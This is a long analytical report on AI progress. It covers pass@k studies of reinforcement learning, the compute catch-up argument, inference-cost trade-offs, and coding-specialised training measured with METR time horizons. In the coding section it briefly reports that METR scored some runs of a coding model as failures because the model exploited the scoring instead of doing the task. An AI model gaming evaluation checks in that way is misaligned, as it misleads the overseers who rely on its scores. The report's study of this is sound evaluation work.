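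Researchers try to tell these apart with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For one problem with a chance of success p on each attempt, it is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A hypothetical test with two problems shows how training can make a model more reliable while reducing the range of problems it can solve. Before training, the model solves one problem in 30% of attempts and the other in 2%. Afterwards, it solves the easier one in 90% of attempts and never solves the harder one. Its average on a single attempt rises from 16% to 45%. But given 256 attempts at each problem, it would almost certainly have solved both before training, and now it can solve only one.

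Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that trained models did better than their base models on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. This held in mathematics, programming and problems that involve images. On a mathematics and science test called Minerva, a base model with 32 billion parameters outscored its trained version by about 9 percentage points when both had 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the success rate on a single attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

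A base model given enough attempts will sometimes reach a right answer by accident, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in a set of school mathematics questions. The base model solved 25 of these, with at least one valid line of reasoning for 24. The trained model also solved 25, with valid reasoning for 23. Luck is an even less likely explanation for the programming results, because a random program is very unlikely to pass every test.

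The team also checked whether the base model might have written the trained model's answers. The base model assigned those answers high probabilities, similar to those of its own most likely answers, but the check covered only two problems. On a competition mathematics test, the base model could also solve almost all the problems that the trained model could.

By contrast, distillation, which trains a model on worked solutions from a stronger model, did widen the range of problems the trained model could solve. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model limited what reinforcement learning, as then practised, could achieve. They left open whether much longer training, better exploration or tasks with many rounds of interaction could overcome this limit.

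In *Slowdown After 2028*, Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI scaling on the forum LessWrong, points out that in these results the base model overtook the trained one after roughly the same number of attempts, whichever version of the method the researchers used. With more training, the base model overtook it after slightly fewer attempts. If this holds in general, the base model's success rate at that point may be an upper limit for the trained model, no matter how long the training lasts.

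Longer training gave a different result. ProRL, a 2025 project summarised by Khatri and colleagues, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for about 2,000 steps, using 16,000 GPU-hours and a mix of reasoning tasks. The project reported that the trained model used solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities. It also took special measures to keep the model's answers varied, so the length of training may not be the only reason for the difference. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that the order of tasks matters too. This is plausible because a model learns nothing from a task it never solves, but practice on easier tasks can raise its chance of success enough for it to start learning from harder ones.

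Cheng and colleagues found that both sides can be right, depending on the tasks and the model. They trained a Qwen model from Alibaba and a Gemma model from Google on the same 48,000 mathematics problems and tested them with up to 1,024 attempts. The results most often matched those of Yue and colleagues, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, the Qwen model's success rate on a single attempt rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share of problems it solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%. Adding 5,000 coding problems to the training reversed the direction of the change on a competitive programming test.

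The researchers also compared the strategies that the Qwen model used on 240 questions before and after training. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. In one programming problem, all 16 of the base model's answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's 16 used a faster search.

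This doesn't prove that the training created new strategies. A strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time would be missing from a sample of 16 answers about 44% of the time. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that changing how often a model chooses its existing strategies can produce both results. When training favours a formerly rare strategy, the model starts solving problems that need it, but it uses other strategies less often and stops solving problems that need those.

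A small change in how often a model uses a rare strategy can matter a great deal. If the model finds a working strategy once in 10,000 attempts, it has about a 10% chance of solving the problem within 1,024 attempts. If training makes that strategy a hundred times more common, the model is practically certain to succeed in that many attempts. The base model arguably already had the ability, but it succeeded too rarely to be of much use.

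The argument over pass@k therefore matters less for agents than it first appears. Suppose a job has 20 steps, and the base model gets each one right half the time. It would complete the job about once in a million attempts, so even 1,024 attempts would almost certainly fail. If training raises the success rate on each step to 95%, the agent completes the job 36% of the time. The agent has learned no new kind of step, but it can now do a job that was practically impossible for the base model. Real agents can sometimes notice and correct mistakes, so the figures would differ. Repeated attempts are also of limited use outside tests because there is often no way to tell which attempt was right.

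Making existing skills more reliable can therefore lengthen the time horizon considerably. It can't do so indefinitely on the same base model, because success on each step can't exceed 100%, and some jobs need a step that the model never gets right. It's unclear how soon developers will reach that limit, because most of the pass@k experiments used small models and short problems, and the largest training runs have been far bigger.

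### The catch-up argument

The limited supply of computation is another reason to expect a slowdown, Josh You argued in May 2025 in Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?*. OpenAI used ten times as much computation to train o3 as o1, a figure that almost certainly counts only the reasoning stage, and released o3 four months after o1. Developers could increase reasoning training this quickly because it began as a small part of total training computation. Once it made up a large part, it could grow only as fast as the total, which was increasing about fourfold a year.

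There is little information about how much companies spent on reinforcement learning at first. Epoch estimated that it cost about $1 million for DeepSeek's R1 model, or 20% of the cost of pre-training the base model. Khatri and colleagues put the share at 3.75% for R1-Zero, a closely related model. The share was below 1% for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, although Nvidia had first trained that model on examples written by other reasoning models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that every company was still spending little on reinforcement learning and that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 brought huge gains.

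The uncertainty makes less difference than one might expect. If reinforcement learning starts at one hundredth of the total and grows tenfold every four months, while the total grows fourfold a year, then after t months its size relative to the total is

0.01 × 10^(t/4) / 4^(t/12)

This reaches 1 after about 10 months. In that time, reinforcement learning has grown about 316-fold and the total about 3.2-fold. Other assumptions give these catch-up times, in months:

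| Starting share | Tenfold every 3 months | Tenfold every 4 months | Tenfold every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/5 | 2 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 1/100 | 7 | 10 | 13 |
| 1/1,000 | 11 | 15 | 20 |

Counting from May 2025, the middle case ends in March 2026 and the slowest in January 2027. Josh You expected reinforcement learning to catch up by 2026 if training near the scale of R1 kept growing tenfold every three to five months. The calculation is slightly generous, because developers can't spend the total on reinforcement learning alone if they also need a new base model.

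After the catch-up, a tenfold increase would take about 20 months instead of four. If each tenfold increase still improved performance by the same amount, progress from this source would slow to a fifth of its former speed. Models would keep their earlier gains.

In 2025, Nesov applied the same reasoning to METR's time horizons. He thought it plausible that the recent acceleration came from reinforcement learning catching up with pre-training. If so, and if the acceleration ended soon, it would permanently move the older trend forward by less than a year. *METR Time Horizons* gives a larger estimate, about two years, because it assumes the fast pace lasted through both 2024 and 2025.

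Josh You noted that the argument could be wrong in either direction. Developers might run short of suitable problems before they run short of computation, or find that the necessary experiments cost much more than the final training run. But better data and methods might have caused most of the progress, which could then stay fast after growth in computation slows.

### What happened in 2026

At least one developer has used more computation to train a model after pre-training than during it. In February, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) announced this coding model, which was built on the same pre-trained model as its predecessor but with 20 times as much reinforcement learning. Scores on the company's own set of real coding problems kept rising throughout the reinforcement learning, with the largest gains on difficult tasks.

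This is close to an ideal experiment, since the base model stayed the same while the training increased. It shows that gains can continue after reinforcement learning overtakes pre-training, at least in coding. But Cursor would find it harder to repeat a twentyfold increase. Once the two stages cost the same, raising reinforcement learning's share to 90% of a fixed budget increases spending on it only 1.8 times. More than doubling it would require a larger budget.

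Cursor switched to a stronger base model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, for Composer 2 and kept it for Composer 2.5. Pulse 2.0's *Cursor* reported that the company then began training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times more total computation. The company was still scaling up reinforcement learning, but it was also investing in a new base model that could raise the limit on what this training can achieve.

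The largest developers publish much less about their budgets. Khatri and colleagues describe an increase from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4 similar to the one from o1 to o3. In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, Kantrowitz (2026) reports that Scale AI, which supplies training data and tasks to several large developers, said more than half of its training work involved reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. This shows a rapid change in what developers were buying, but it doesn't measure how much of their computation went to reinforcement learning. The public evidence suggests that the period of very fast catch-up was ending at some large developers, but it doesn't establish when.

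The total also had more room to grow than the simple calculation assumes. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* found that training released models takes less than half of a company's research and development computation, with the rest including experiments. A company could therefore enlarge its final runs by cutting back on experiments. It could also do less pre-training. GPT-5 used less pre-training computation than its predecessor, according to an Epoch estimate reported by Transformer.

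OpenAI and Anthropic were also increasing their computation faster than the world as a whole, and Epoch AI expected this to continue through 2026 in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. These reserves can delay the slowdown, but each is limited. A company can move computation out of experiments only once, and doing so may slow its search for better methods. As the leading developers take a larger share of the world's AI chips, growth in their computation will depend more on how fast manufacturers can produce chips.

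METR's November results, described in the previous section, don't show the sharp slowdown that the catch-up argument suggested. This is evidence against the idea that progress would slow as soon as reinforcement learning reached the scale of pre-training, but progress could still return gradually to the old pace by 2027.

Figures from Anthropic suggest why. In December, its chief science officer said that most Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. As early as May 2025, You had put the largest training runs above that level. Anthropic's strongest models may be exceptions, and the figure doesn't separate reinforcement learning from pre-training. But if many of the year's models improved without record amounts of computation, better methods and training tasks probably produced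 much of the gain, as You had thought possible.

The argument therefore seems right about computation, because nobody can keep increasing one part of a computing budget tenfold every few months when the whole budget grows fourfold a year. The early increase in computation for reinforcement learning could happen only once, and at Cursor it is largely over. But the argument seems too confident about what would follow, because progress depended on more than that increase, and developers can keep improving the tasks, the methods and the base models.

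Some of the gains may also depend on letting trained models write more when people use them. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates that it takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the benefit of 100 times more inference compute, although Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) considers the data behind such comparisons thin. Tillman's *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (2026) attributes much of the recent speed-up to long reasoning that models learned through reinforcement learning. He adds that some newer models keep improving when they get far more computation per task than they ever used in training.

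## Longer reasoning at run time: gains paid for with every use

A developer pays for training once, but longer reasoning costs money every time the model runs, so the gains from it last only while users keep paying. Models have also improved with a fixed token budget, so higher spending explains only part of recent progress, though on some tests it explains a large part.

### Why more writing helps

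A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and does roughly the same amount of calculation for each one. A model that answers at once therefore does very little calculation to reach its solution. Writing out its working first allows more calculation and lets each token build on earlier results, so a long multiplication becomes a series of short ones. The model can also check a result or drop a bad approach. An agent can use the extra tokens to run more commands and fix more mistakes.

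Scores often rise with the logarithm of the number of tokens:

S = a + b log₁₀ T

Here S is the score, T is the number of tokens, and a and b depend on the model and the test. For early reasoning models, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord found that a hundredfold increase in tokens commonly raised scores from about 20% to 80%, so b is about 30 percentage points. Going from 1,000 tokens to 10,000 therefore adds about 30 points. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 adds the same amount but takes ten times as many extra tokens. The rule can describe only the middle of the range, since no score can exceed 100%.

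The mix of tasks may explain this pattern. Suppose a test has equal numbers of problems that need a thousand, ten thousand, a hundred thousand and a million tokens. Each tenfold increase in the token limit makes one more group solvable, so the score rises by the same amount each time. *More compute, more capability* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives a similar explanation for software and cybersecurity tasks. Theory about when longer reasoning helps is still limited, according to *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning* (2026).

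Longer reasoning helps little when the model lacks a fact. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), accuracy barely changed when OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens. Longer reasoning can even lead models to abandon correct answers, as Zhou, Ling and colleagues found in *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026). AISI reports the largest gains where agents can check their own work, for example by running code.

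Higher spending caps can raise agents' scores, even though the most expensive runs are not always the most successful. When agents repeated the same coding problem in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), their success peaked in runs of intermediate cost. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) gave five models the same tasks with spending caps from $1 to $50, and higher caps raised scores. Under any one cap, models scored lower on the tasks where they used more tokens, probably because those tasks were harder, but a higher cap can still help a model succeed on some of them.

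### Paying once and paying every time

The average cost of a job is

F / N + c

where F is the cost of training, N is the number of jobs the model does and c is the cost of running it for one job. Suppose a developer spends an extra $50 million on training. That adds 5 cents per job if the model does a billion jobs, and half a cent if it does ten billion. Now suppose the developer instead lets the model write 30 times as much, which raises the running cost from 1 cent to 30. The extra 29 cents per job stays the same however many jobs there are, and comes to $2.9 billion for ten billion jobs.

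### The step from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet

In *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimated how much extra pre-training would have matched the first reasoning models. They fitted an S-shaped curve relating pre-training computation to test scores for one company's models, then read off how much computation would have produced the reasoning model's score. They divided this by the computation used for the corresponding model without reasoning to get the compute-equivalent gain.

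The gain from GPT-4o to o1 was about ninefold on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. From the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, estimates of the gain ranged from 1-fold to 100-fold, with a central value of about 10-fold.

Users can switch off Claude 3.7 Sonnet's long reasoning, which let Ho and Berg split its gain over 3.5 Sonnet into two parts. They attributed the gain with long reasoning off to training, and the rest to longer reasoning. The two parts were roughly equal. Because compute-equivalent gains multiply, an equal split of a tenfold gain means about 3.2-fold from each. Switching on long reasoning made the model write 10 to 20 times as many tokens.

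These figures are rough because Ho and Berg had few data points and had to assume that 3.7 Sonnet was 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. Also, 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as much as its predecessor even with long reasoning off, so some of the apparent effect of training came from longer answers.

Ord adjusted for that difference. He drew a line through 3.7 Sonnet's scores at various lengths and used it to estimate what the model would have scored if it wrote no more than 3.5 Sonnet. The gains, in percentage points, were:

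| Test | Gain at the old length | Further gain from writing more | Share from writing more |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (school competition problems) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder competition problems) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

By this estimate, most of the gain disappears if the new model is allowed to write no more than the old one. The training still mattered, because it taught the model to make good use of answers up to 30 times as long, which the older model probably couldn't have done. The shares show how much of the gain users have to pay for again with each use, but they are much weaker evidence of what caused it.

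### Ord's case that training is a poor substitute

Developers could avoid the recurring cost by using more reinforcement learning to raise scores without lengthening the reasoning, but Ord argues that this is too expensive. In charts that OpenAI published with o1, a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score on a mathematics test from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The second slope is about half the first, so a tenfold increase in training compute raises the score as much as a roughly threefold (√10) increase in inference compute.

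Later models fit this pattern. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and o3 matched o1's scores using about a third as many tokens. GPT-5 then matched o3's scores using about a third as many tokens as o3, though Ord had to guess how much reinforcement learning GPT-5 had received.

This was good value while reinforcement learning cost little. If its cost grows from 1% of the cost of pre-training to 10%, the total training bill rises by about 9%, and every later use needs only a third of the tokens for the same result. Once reinforcement learning costs as much as pre-training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total bill by 5.5. In late 2025 Ord expected perhaps one or two more cheap increases.

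He also estimated that matching a hundredfold increase in pre-training, roughly the step between early GPT generations, would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning. This estimate is much less certain, because it is the product of several rough conversions, one of which comes from research on board games.

Ord offers a possible reason in Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). During most of pre-training, each token gives the model about 3 bits of new information to learn from, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. In reinforcement learning on a pass-or-fail task, the model may write 10,000 tokens, or a million on long agent tasks, before it gets a result. That result carries

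H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits, where p is the model's chance of success. The maximum is one bit, when p is one half. At a 10% chance of success it is 0.47. Reinforcement learning therefore supplies tens of thousands to millions of times less information per token.

Ord points out that these are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that partial credit would raise the limit for reinforcement learning. Some bits are also more useful than others. For example, it is more useful to know whether a program works than to know the exact wording of a hasty forum comment.

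### Replies to Ord

The AI researcher Jacob Hilton objected that low information doesn't explain a shallow slope. Suppose that pre-training with computation C gives a score of a + b log C, and that reinforcement learning is k times less efficient. Its score is then

a + b log(C / k) = (a − b log k) + b log C

On a logarithmic plot, the curve moves sideways but keeps its slope. Once a developer has made up for the penalty k, the next tenfold increase brings the same benefit as before. The slope becomes shallower only if efficiency keeps falling as training continues.

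Ord accepted this and suggested that the growing length of answers could be part of the explanation. While DeepSeek trained its R1 model, answers grew steadily from about 500 tokens to 9,000. If length rises in proportion to the number of training steps, computation rises with the square of that number, so a hundredfold increase in computation allows only ten times as many steps. That would halve the slope, but it wouldn't account for the whole gap Ord had estimated between reinforcement learning and pre-training.

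Hilton expected a smaller penalty because developers could control the length of answers and improve the training tasks. He guessed that to match a given increase in pre-training, reinforcement learning would have to grow by that increase raised to a power of 1.5 to 2, whereas Ord's figures imply a power of 3. Matching a hundredfold increase in pre-training would then take 1,000 to 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning, instead of a million times. That is still a large increase, but it could be within reach over several years.

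Epoch AI added that Ord had read the slopes from a few points on charts whose axes had no numbers. In one study of smaller training runs, a better method had more than twice the slope of a common older one. A doubled slope at the scale of o3 would eliminate the disadvantage Ord measured for training relative to inference. Nobody outside the companies can check whether newer methods achieve this, so the tenfold-for-threefold ratio describes OpenAI's models of 2024 and 2025 better than it predicts later ones.

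Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project made a different objection, that the main purpose of reinforcement learning is to raise the level at which more inference stops helping. He thought it implausible that xAI could match the finished Grok 4 by taking the model as it was before reinforcement learning and letting it write a hundred times as much. Ord's exchange rate seems to imply that xAI could, if the finished model had received 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

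Ord replied that he agreed about the higher ceiling but that his point was about cost. Users must also pay for the longer reasoning to benefit from the higher ceiling. The two positions are compatible, but they suggest different forecasts. If each round of training raises the ceiling, capability can keep growing for as long as users find the harder jobs worth the price.

### Progress at a fixed token budget

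Evidence from 2026 mostly supports Kokotajlo's view of the ceiling. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested three successive models from OpenAI and three from Anthropic on five benchmarks, with the same scaffold and limits of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets. METR (2026) quotes the paper's finding that this came mainly from solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably, and less from using fewer tokens. But the models also differed in pre-training and data, so reinforcement learning may not account for all of the improvement.

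AISI measured the same effect in time horizons. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, the 80% horizon on its cybersecurity tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper with a limit of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. Each trend uses the same limit for all models, so rising token budgets can't explain either one. The newer models make better use of a large budget.

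Raising the token limit still makes a big difference. At the frontier, a twentyfold increase, from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million, lengthened the horizon sevenfold, from about 2 hours to 14. That equals about 13 months of progress if the horizon doubles every 4.7 months. METR sets its limits high enough for each model's success rate to level off, so its horizon trend includes any growth in the number of tokens that models can use productively.

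Larger models cost more per token, so holding the number of tokens fixed doesn't hold the price fixed. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) uses scores and prices from April 2024 to November 2025 to compare how fast scores rose with and without adjusting for the cost of running each test. On GPQA Diamond, scores rose about half as fast after the adjustment. The best models' scores rose only 14% faster than cost-adjusted scores on competition mathematics, and only 12% faster on SWE-bench Verified, a test of real software repairs.

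Higher spending therefore accounts for much of the progress on science questions but apparently little of the progress on mathematics and software. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have improved performance in those two areas without directly raising running costs. The software result is weak because it rests on only 13 data points.

### The cost of an hour's work

An agent's cost is better measured per hour of human work it replaces than per task. Tasks are getting longer, so the cost per task can rise without agents becoming less economical.

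Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025) takes this figure from a METR chart of time horizon against spending. At their cheapest points, the agents cost between 40 cents per human hour, for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and $40, for o3. METR's human programmers cost about $120 an hour. Costs rose steeply near the limit of an agent's ability. GPT-5 cost about $13 per human hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks. The cost of o3 reached $350 per human hour.

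Failures raise the cost further. A two-hour task at $120 an hour costs $240 per attempt, so if half the attempts succeed, each success costs $480 on average, twice the human price. Even that figure holds only if the user can spot failures and a new attempt is as likely to succeed as the first.

Ord found that models with longer time horizons tended to cost more per hour of equivalent human work, and called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially. But the chart covered few models, and METR's estimates of OpenAI's prices may have been several times too high. In September 2025, METR's David Rein said in the AXRP episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* that agents were still much cheaper than people, though he expected very long tasks to become expensive.

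AISI's results are more encouraging. On its own tasks and METR's, the fewest tokens any agent needed to complete a task rose in proportion to the time a human would take, raised to a power of about 0.7 to 1. A task that takes a human ten times as long would therefore need about 5 to 10 times as many tokens, so tokens per hour of human work would stay level or fall. These figures cover only the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each task, so they show the minimum achieved rather than typical use.

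By late 2026, costs differed more between models than quality did. *MKA* (2026), a Google benchmark, has 200 professional tasks, such as producing spreadsheets and slide decks from a mixture of files. All four models ran in the same scaffold:

| Model | Tokens per task | Cost per task | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 40.5 million | $35.28 | 73.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 7.1 million | $5.63 | 71.9% |
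| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20.0 million | $10.29 | 71.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4 million | $6.03 | 69.3% |

Fable 5.2 scored 1.4 points higher than Gemini 4 Carbon but cost six times as much. The models read at least 98% of the tokens they used and wrote the rest, because an agent rereads its history at each step. Developers charge less for text the model has already read, so the token count is a poor guide to the bill. The last few points can be especially expensive. On the computer tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), the number of tokens needed for one more point of success grew roughly tenfold as agents approached their ceiling.

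Developers can also reduce the cost of a level of performance they have already reached. According to Epoch AI, o4-mini used 43 million tokens to score about 27% on the FrontierMath benchmark in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 matched that score in December with about 5 million tokens, at a third of the cost. Epoch AI argues that the extra cost of longer reasoning is therefore temporary, with the price of a given capability falling perhaps five- to tenfold a year. This argument works for users who need only last year's performance, but at the frontier costs have kept rising. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the best model on a test rose 3- to 18-fold a year.

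### What can be repeated, and at what price

The first move from short answers to long reasoning gave a one-time gain. Users can raise spending per hour of work, but only until an agent costs as much as a person. Going from GPT-5's $13 per hour of work to a person's $120 is a ninefold increase. By Ord's rule that each tenfold increase adds 30 points to a test score, this would give a one-time gain of about 29 points.

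Cheaper computation makes a small part of the gain repeatable. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that AI chips' performance per dollar improves by 49% a year. Each year, the same money therefore buys about one and a half times as much reasoning as the year before, which adds about 5 points on Ord's scale. Better software adds to this. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (2026) reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

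The larger repeatable gain comes from training that lets models use big token budgets on harder tasks. Developers have managed this over several generations, but they must pay for new training each time, and users must pay for the longer runs. If AISI's relationship between tokens and human time holds, the price per hour of equivalent human work need not rise as tasks get longer.

Total capacity could still become a limit. If capacity grows 4.6-fold a year, a hundredfold increase in tokens per job would use up three years of growth, even if the number of jobs stayed the same. Some users' use is growing much faster than that. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers, valued at public prices, was doubling about every month, which would multiply it by about 4,000 in a year.

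## Coding-specialised training, and whether it carries over to other work

Training on programming tasks has made models far better at programming, but the gain shrinks as the work becomes harder for a computer to check. The gain carries over to mathematics, where checking is easy, and partly to office work. Inside AI companies, agents have improved quickly at jobs that take people several hours, but they still often fail at much shorter ones.

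### How developers turn software into training tasks

In September 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 trained on additional coding data, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI debuts GPT-5-Codex model to automate time-consuming coding tasks* (2025).

The most plentiful raw material for coding tasks is the history of existing software projects, which programmers keep in repositories. Suppose a programmer once fixed a bug and added tests to prove that the fix worked. To turn this into a training task, a developer restores the project to its state just before the fix, installs it in an isolated container and checks that the new tests fail. The developer then applies the original fix and checks that the tests pass. The model receives the old code and a description of the bug, and its reward depends on whether its fix passes the hidden tests.

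Scripts can do much of this for thousands of projects. But old software often fails to install, a description may leave out something the tests check, and a bad fix may pass the tests.

Some tasks are too hard for the model to solve even once, so reinforcement learning has no successful attempts to reward. Developers can then pay an expert to do the job, record every command and edit, and train the model to imitate the record. Once the model succeeds occasionally, developers can switch to reinforcement learning.

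Simulated workplaces extend the method to jobs without a test suite. A developer builds mock email, chat and file-sharing systems, and other language models may play the colleagues. A program then checks the result, for example whether the right invoice reached the right client. Someone has to invent the company's records and write the scoring rules, so each workplace takes a lot of labour to build.

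A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so on long jobs the scaffold replaces older parts of the session with a summary, a step called compaction. Training on whole sessions gives the model practice at writing useful summaries and continuing the work from them.

Such training needs a lot of computation for each reward. METR allowed up to 32 million tokens per attempt when it tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding-specialised model from November 2025, and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. Even at 5 million tokens per attempt, training on a group of 16 attempts at one task would take 80 million tokens.

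### Who supplies the tasks, and what they cost

AI companies build some of these tasks themselves and buy others. *How to game the METR plot* names Scale, Mercor and Surge as vendors a developer could hire to produce tasks like METR's. Some newer start-ups specialise in training environments. Jean-Stanislas Denain and Chris Barber interviewed 18 people at such start-ups, newer AI laboratories and the largest developers for a January 2026 guide listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

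Wages give a rough idea of what expert demonstrations cost. Witkin says METR paid the engineers who timed its tasks $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses of $25 to $150 an hour for fast, successful work. At the base rate, 10,000 eight-hour demonstrations would cost $4 million to $8 million. A large developer can easily afford that. Training a model like Google's abandoned Gemini 3.5 Pro can cost up to $400 million, according to a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst cited in iDNES.cz's *Gemini 4 míří k uživatelům. Uvnitř Googlu ale budí pochybnosti a rozpaky*.

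However, demonstrations become more expensive as tasks get longer. If the time horizon doubles every four months and the developer wants the same number of demonstrations at the new length, the cost rises eightfold in a year. After two years, each demonstration would last 512 hours, and 10,000 of them would cost $256 million to $512 million.

Repository tasks avoid most of this expense because programmers have already done the work for other reasons. Reinforcement learning also needs fewer demonstrations than imitation does, since the model produces its own attempts. Software has the largest supply of these cheap tasks, and few other professions keep such complete records of their work alongside automatic tests of whether it succeeded.

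### Specialised and general models of the same generation

Comparing a coding model with the general model it came from shows how much the last round of specialised training added. GPT-5-Codex scored 74.5% on SWE-bench Verified and 51.3% on a test of refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does), according to TechRadar's *OpenAI launches GPT-5-Codex with a 74.5% success rate on real world coding*. It also used up to 93.7% fewer tokens on light tasks.

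OpenAI staff saw the model work alone for more than seven hours, which is not the same as a seven-hour time horizon.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives a better comparison, because METR had put GPT-5 through the same set of tasks:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 26 min |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 h 42 min | 30 min |

METR judged the result to be on trend because it fell between the projections for a four-month and a seven-month doubling time. But the gain over GPT-5, released three months earlier, was only 18%, and even a seven-month doubling time implies a gain of about 35% over three months. On these tasks, specialisation produced no visible jump beyond ordinary progress.

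The effect could be larger than measured, because METR's 95% interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon ran from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. But GPT-5 attempted the same tasks, so many of the errors affect both models. When METR removed seven tasks with ambiguous instructions or other faults, both horizons grew by 28%, bringing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's to 3 hours 28 minutes.

METR counted runs as failures when the model exploited the scoring instead of doing the task. Counting them as successes would have raised the horizon to 3 hours 50 minutes. The model did not seem to do worse outside its usual software, OpenAI's Codex scaffold, which gave a horizon below one hour in a rougher comparison.

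A newer pair points the same way, since GPT-5.3-Codex had no longer a horizon than the older, general GPT-5.2.

These comparisons understate what coding data contributes overall. OpenAI's general models were also trained heavily on programming, so each pair measures only the benefit of adding more. A model with no such training would be a better baseline, but no developer has released one alongside its coding model.

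Specialisation can also lead a developer to accept weaker performance elsewhere. GPT-5.2-Codex scored lower than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on a safety test, and OpenAI considered this acceptable because it did not expect people to use the model for conversation.

### Do time horizons mainly measure training data?

Longer tasks have more steps, so they are more likely to include one the model can't do. On this view, the length of a task matters little in itself, and the time horizon grows because developers give models more practice on the kinds of step that long tasks contain.

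Suppose a task has n steps and the model fails at each one with probability q. If one failure ruins the task, the chance of success is

P = (1 − q)^n

and success falls to 50% when the number of steps reaches

n₅₀ = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − q) ≈ 0.69 / q

An AI model that fails at 2% of steps has an even chance of completing a task with 34 steps. If better training halves the failure rate to 1%, it has the same chance of completing a task with 69 steps. Toby Ord found that a statistical model of this kind, with a constant failure rate, fits METR's data reasonably well.

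The link with data comes from a further assumption, that failures become rarer as a power of the amount of relevant training data:

q = c × D^(−α)

Here D is the amount of data, c is a constant, and α sets how quickly failures fall as data grows. The horizon then rises in proportion to D^α. If developers multiply the data by the same factor every year, the horizon doubles at a steady pace, and if they add data faster, it doubles faster:

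| Yearly growth in relevant data | Doubling time if α = 1 | Doubling time if α = ½ |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 3.6 months | 7 months |
| Fourfold | 6 months | 12 months |
| 1.5-fold | 21 months | 41 months |

When α is 1, the first row is close to METR's recent trend and the second row is close to the older one. This could explain why progress sped up while developers were rapidly expanding reinforcement learning. It would also mean that progress slows once training on checkable tasks can grow only as fast as total computation. But this match is weak evidence because other values of α fit less well, and the calculation gives no independent way to choose α.

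Some of METR's results do fit the explanation. On most tasks of around two hours, GPT-5 either always succeeded or always failed. If every step had carried the same small risk of a mistake, most tasks would have had mixed results. GPT-5 seems instead to have mastered some kinds of step and to be unable to do others.

A result from OpenAI also suggests that a task's familiarity can matter more than its length. METR notes that on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, a job's price did not correlate with the model's success rate, even though price should be a decent guide to the hours an engineer needs. METR's researcher did not know the reason, but more expensive jobs may take longer without involving steps that are less familiar to the model.

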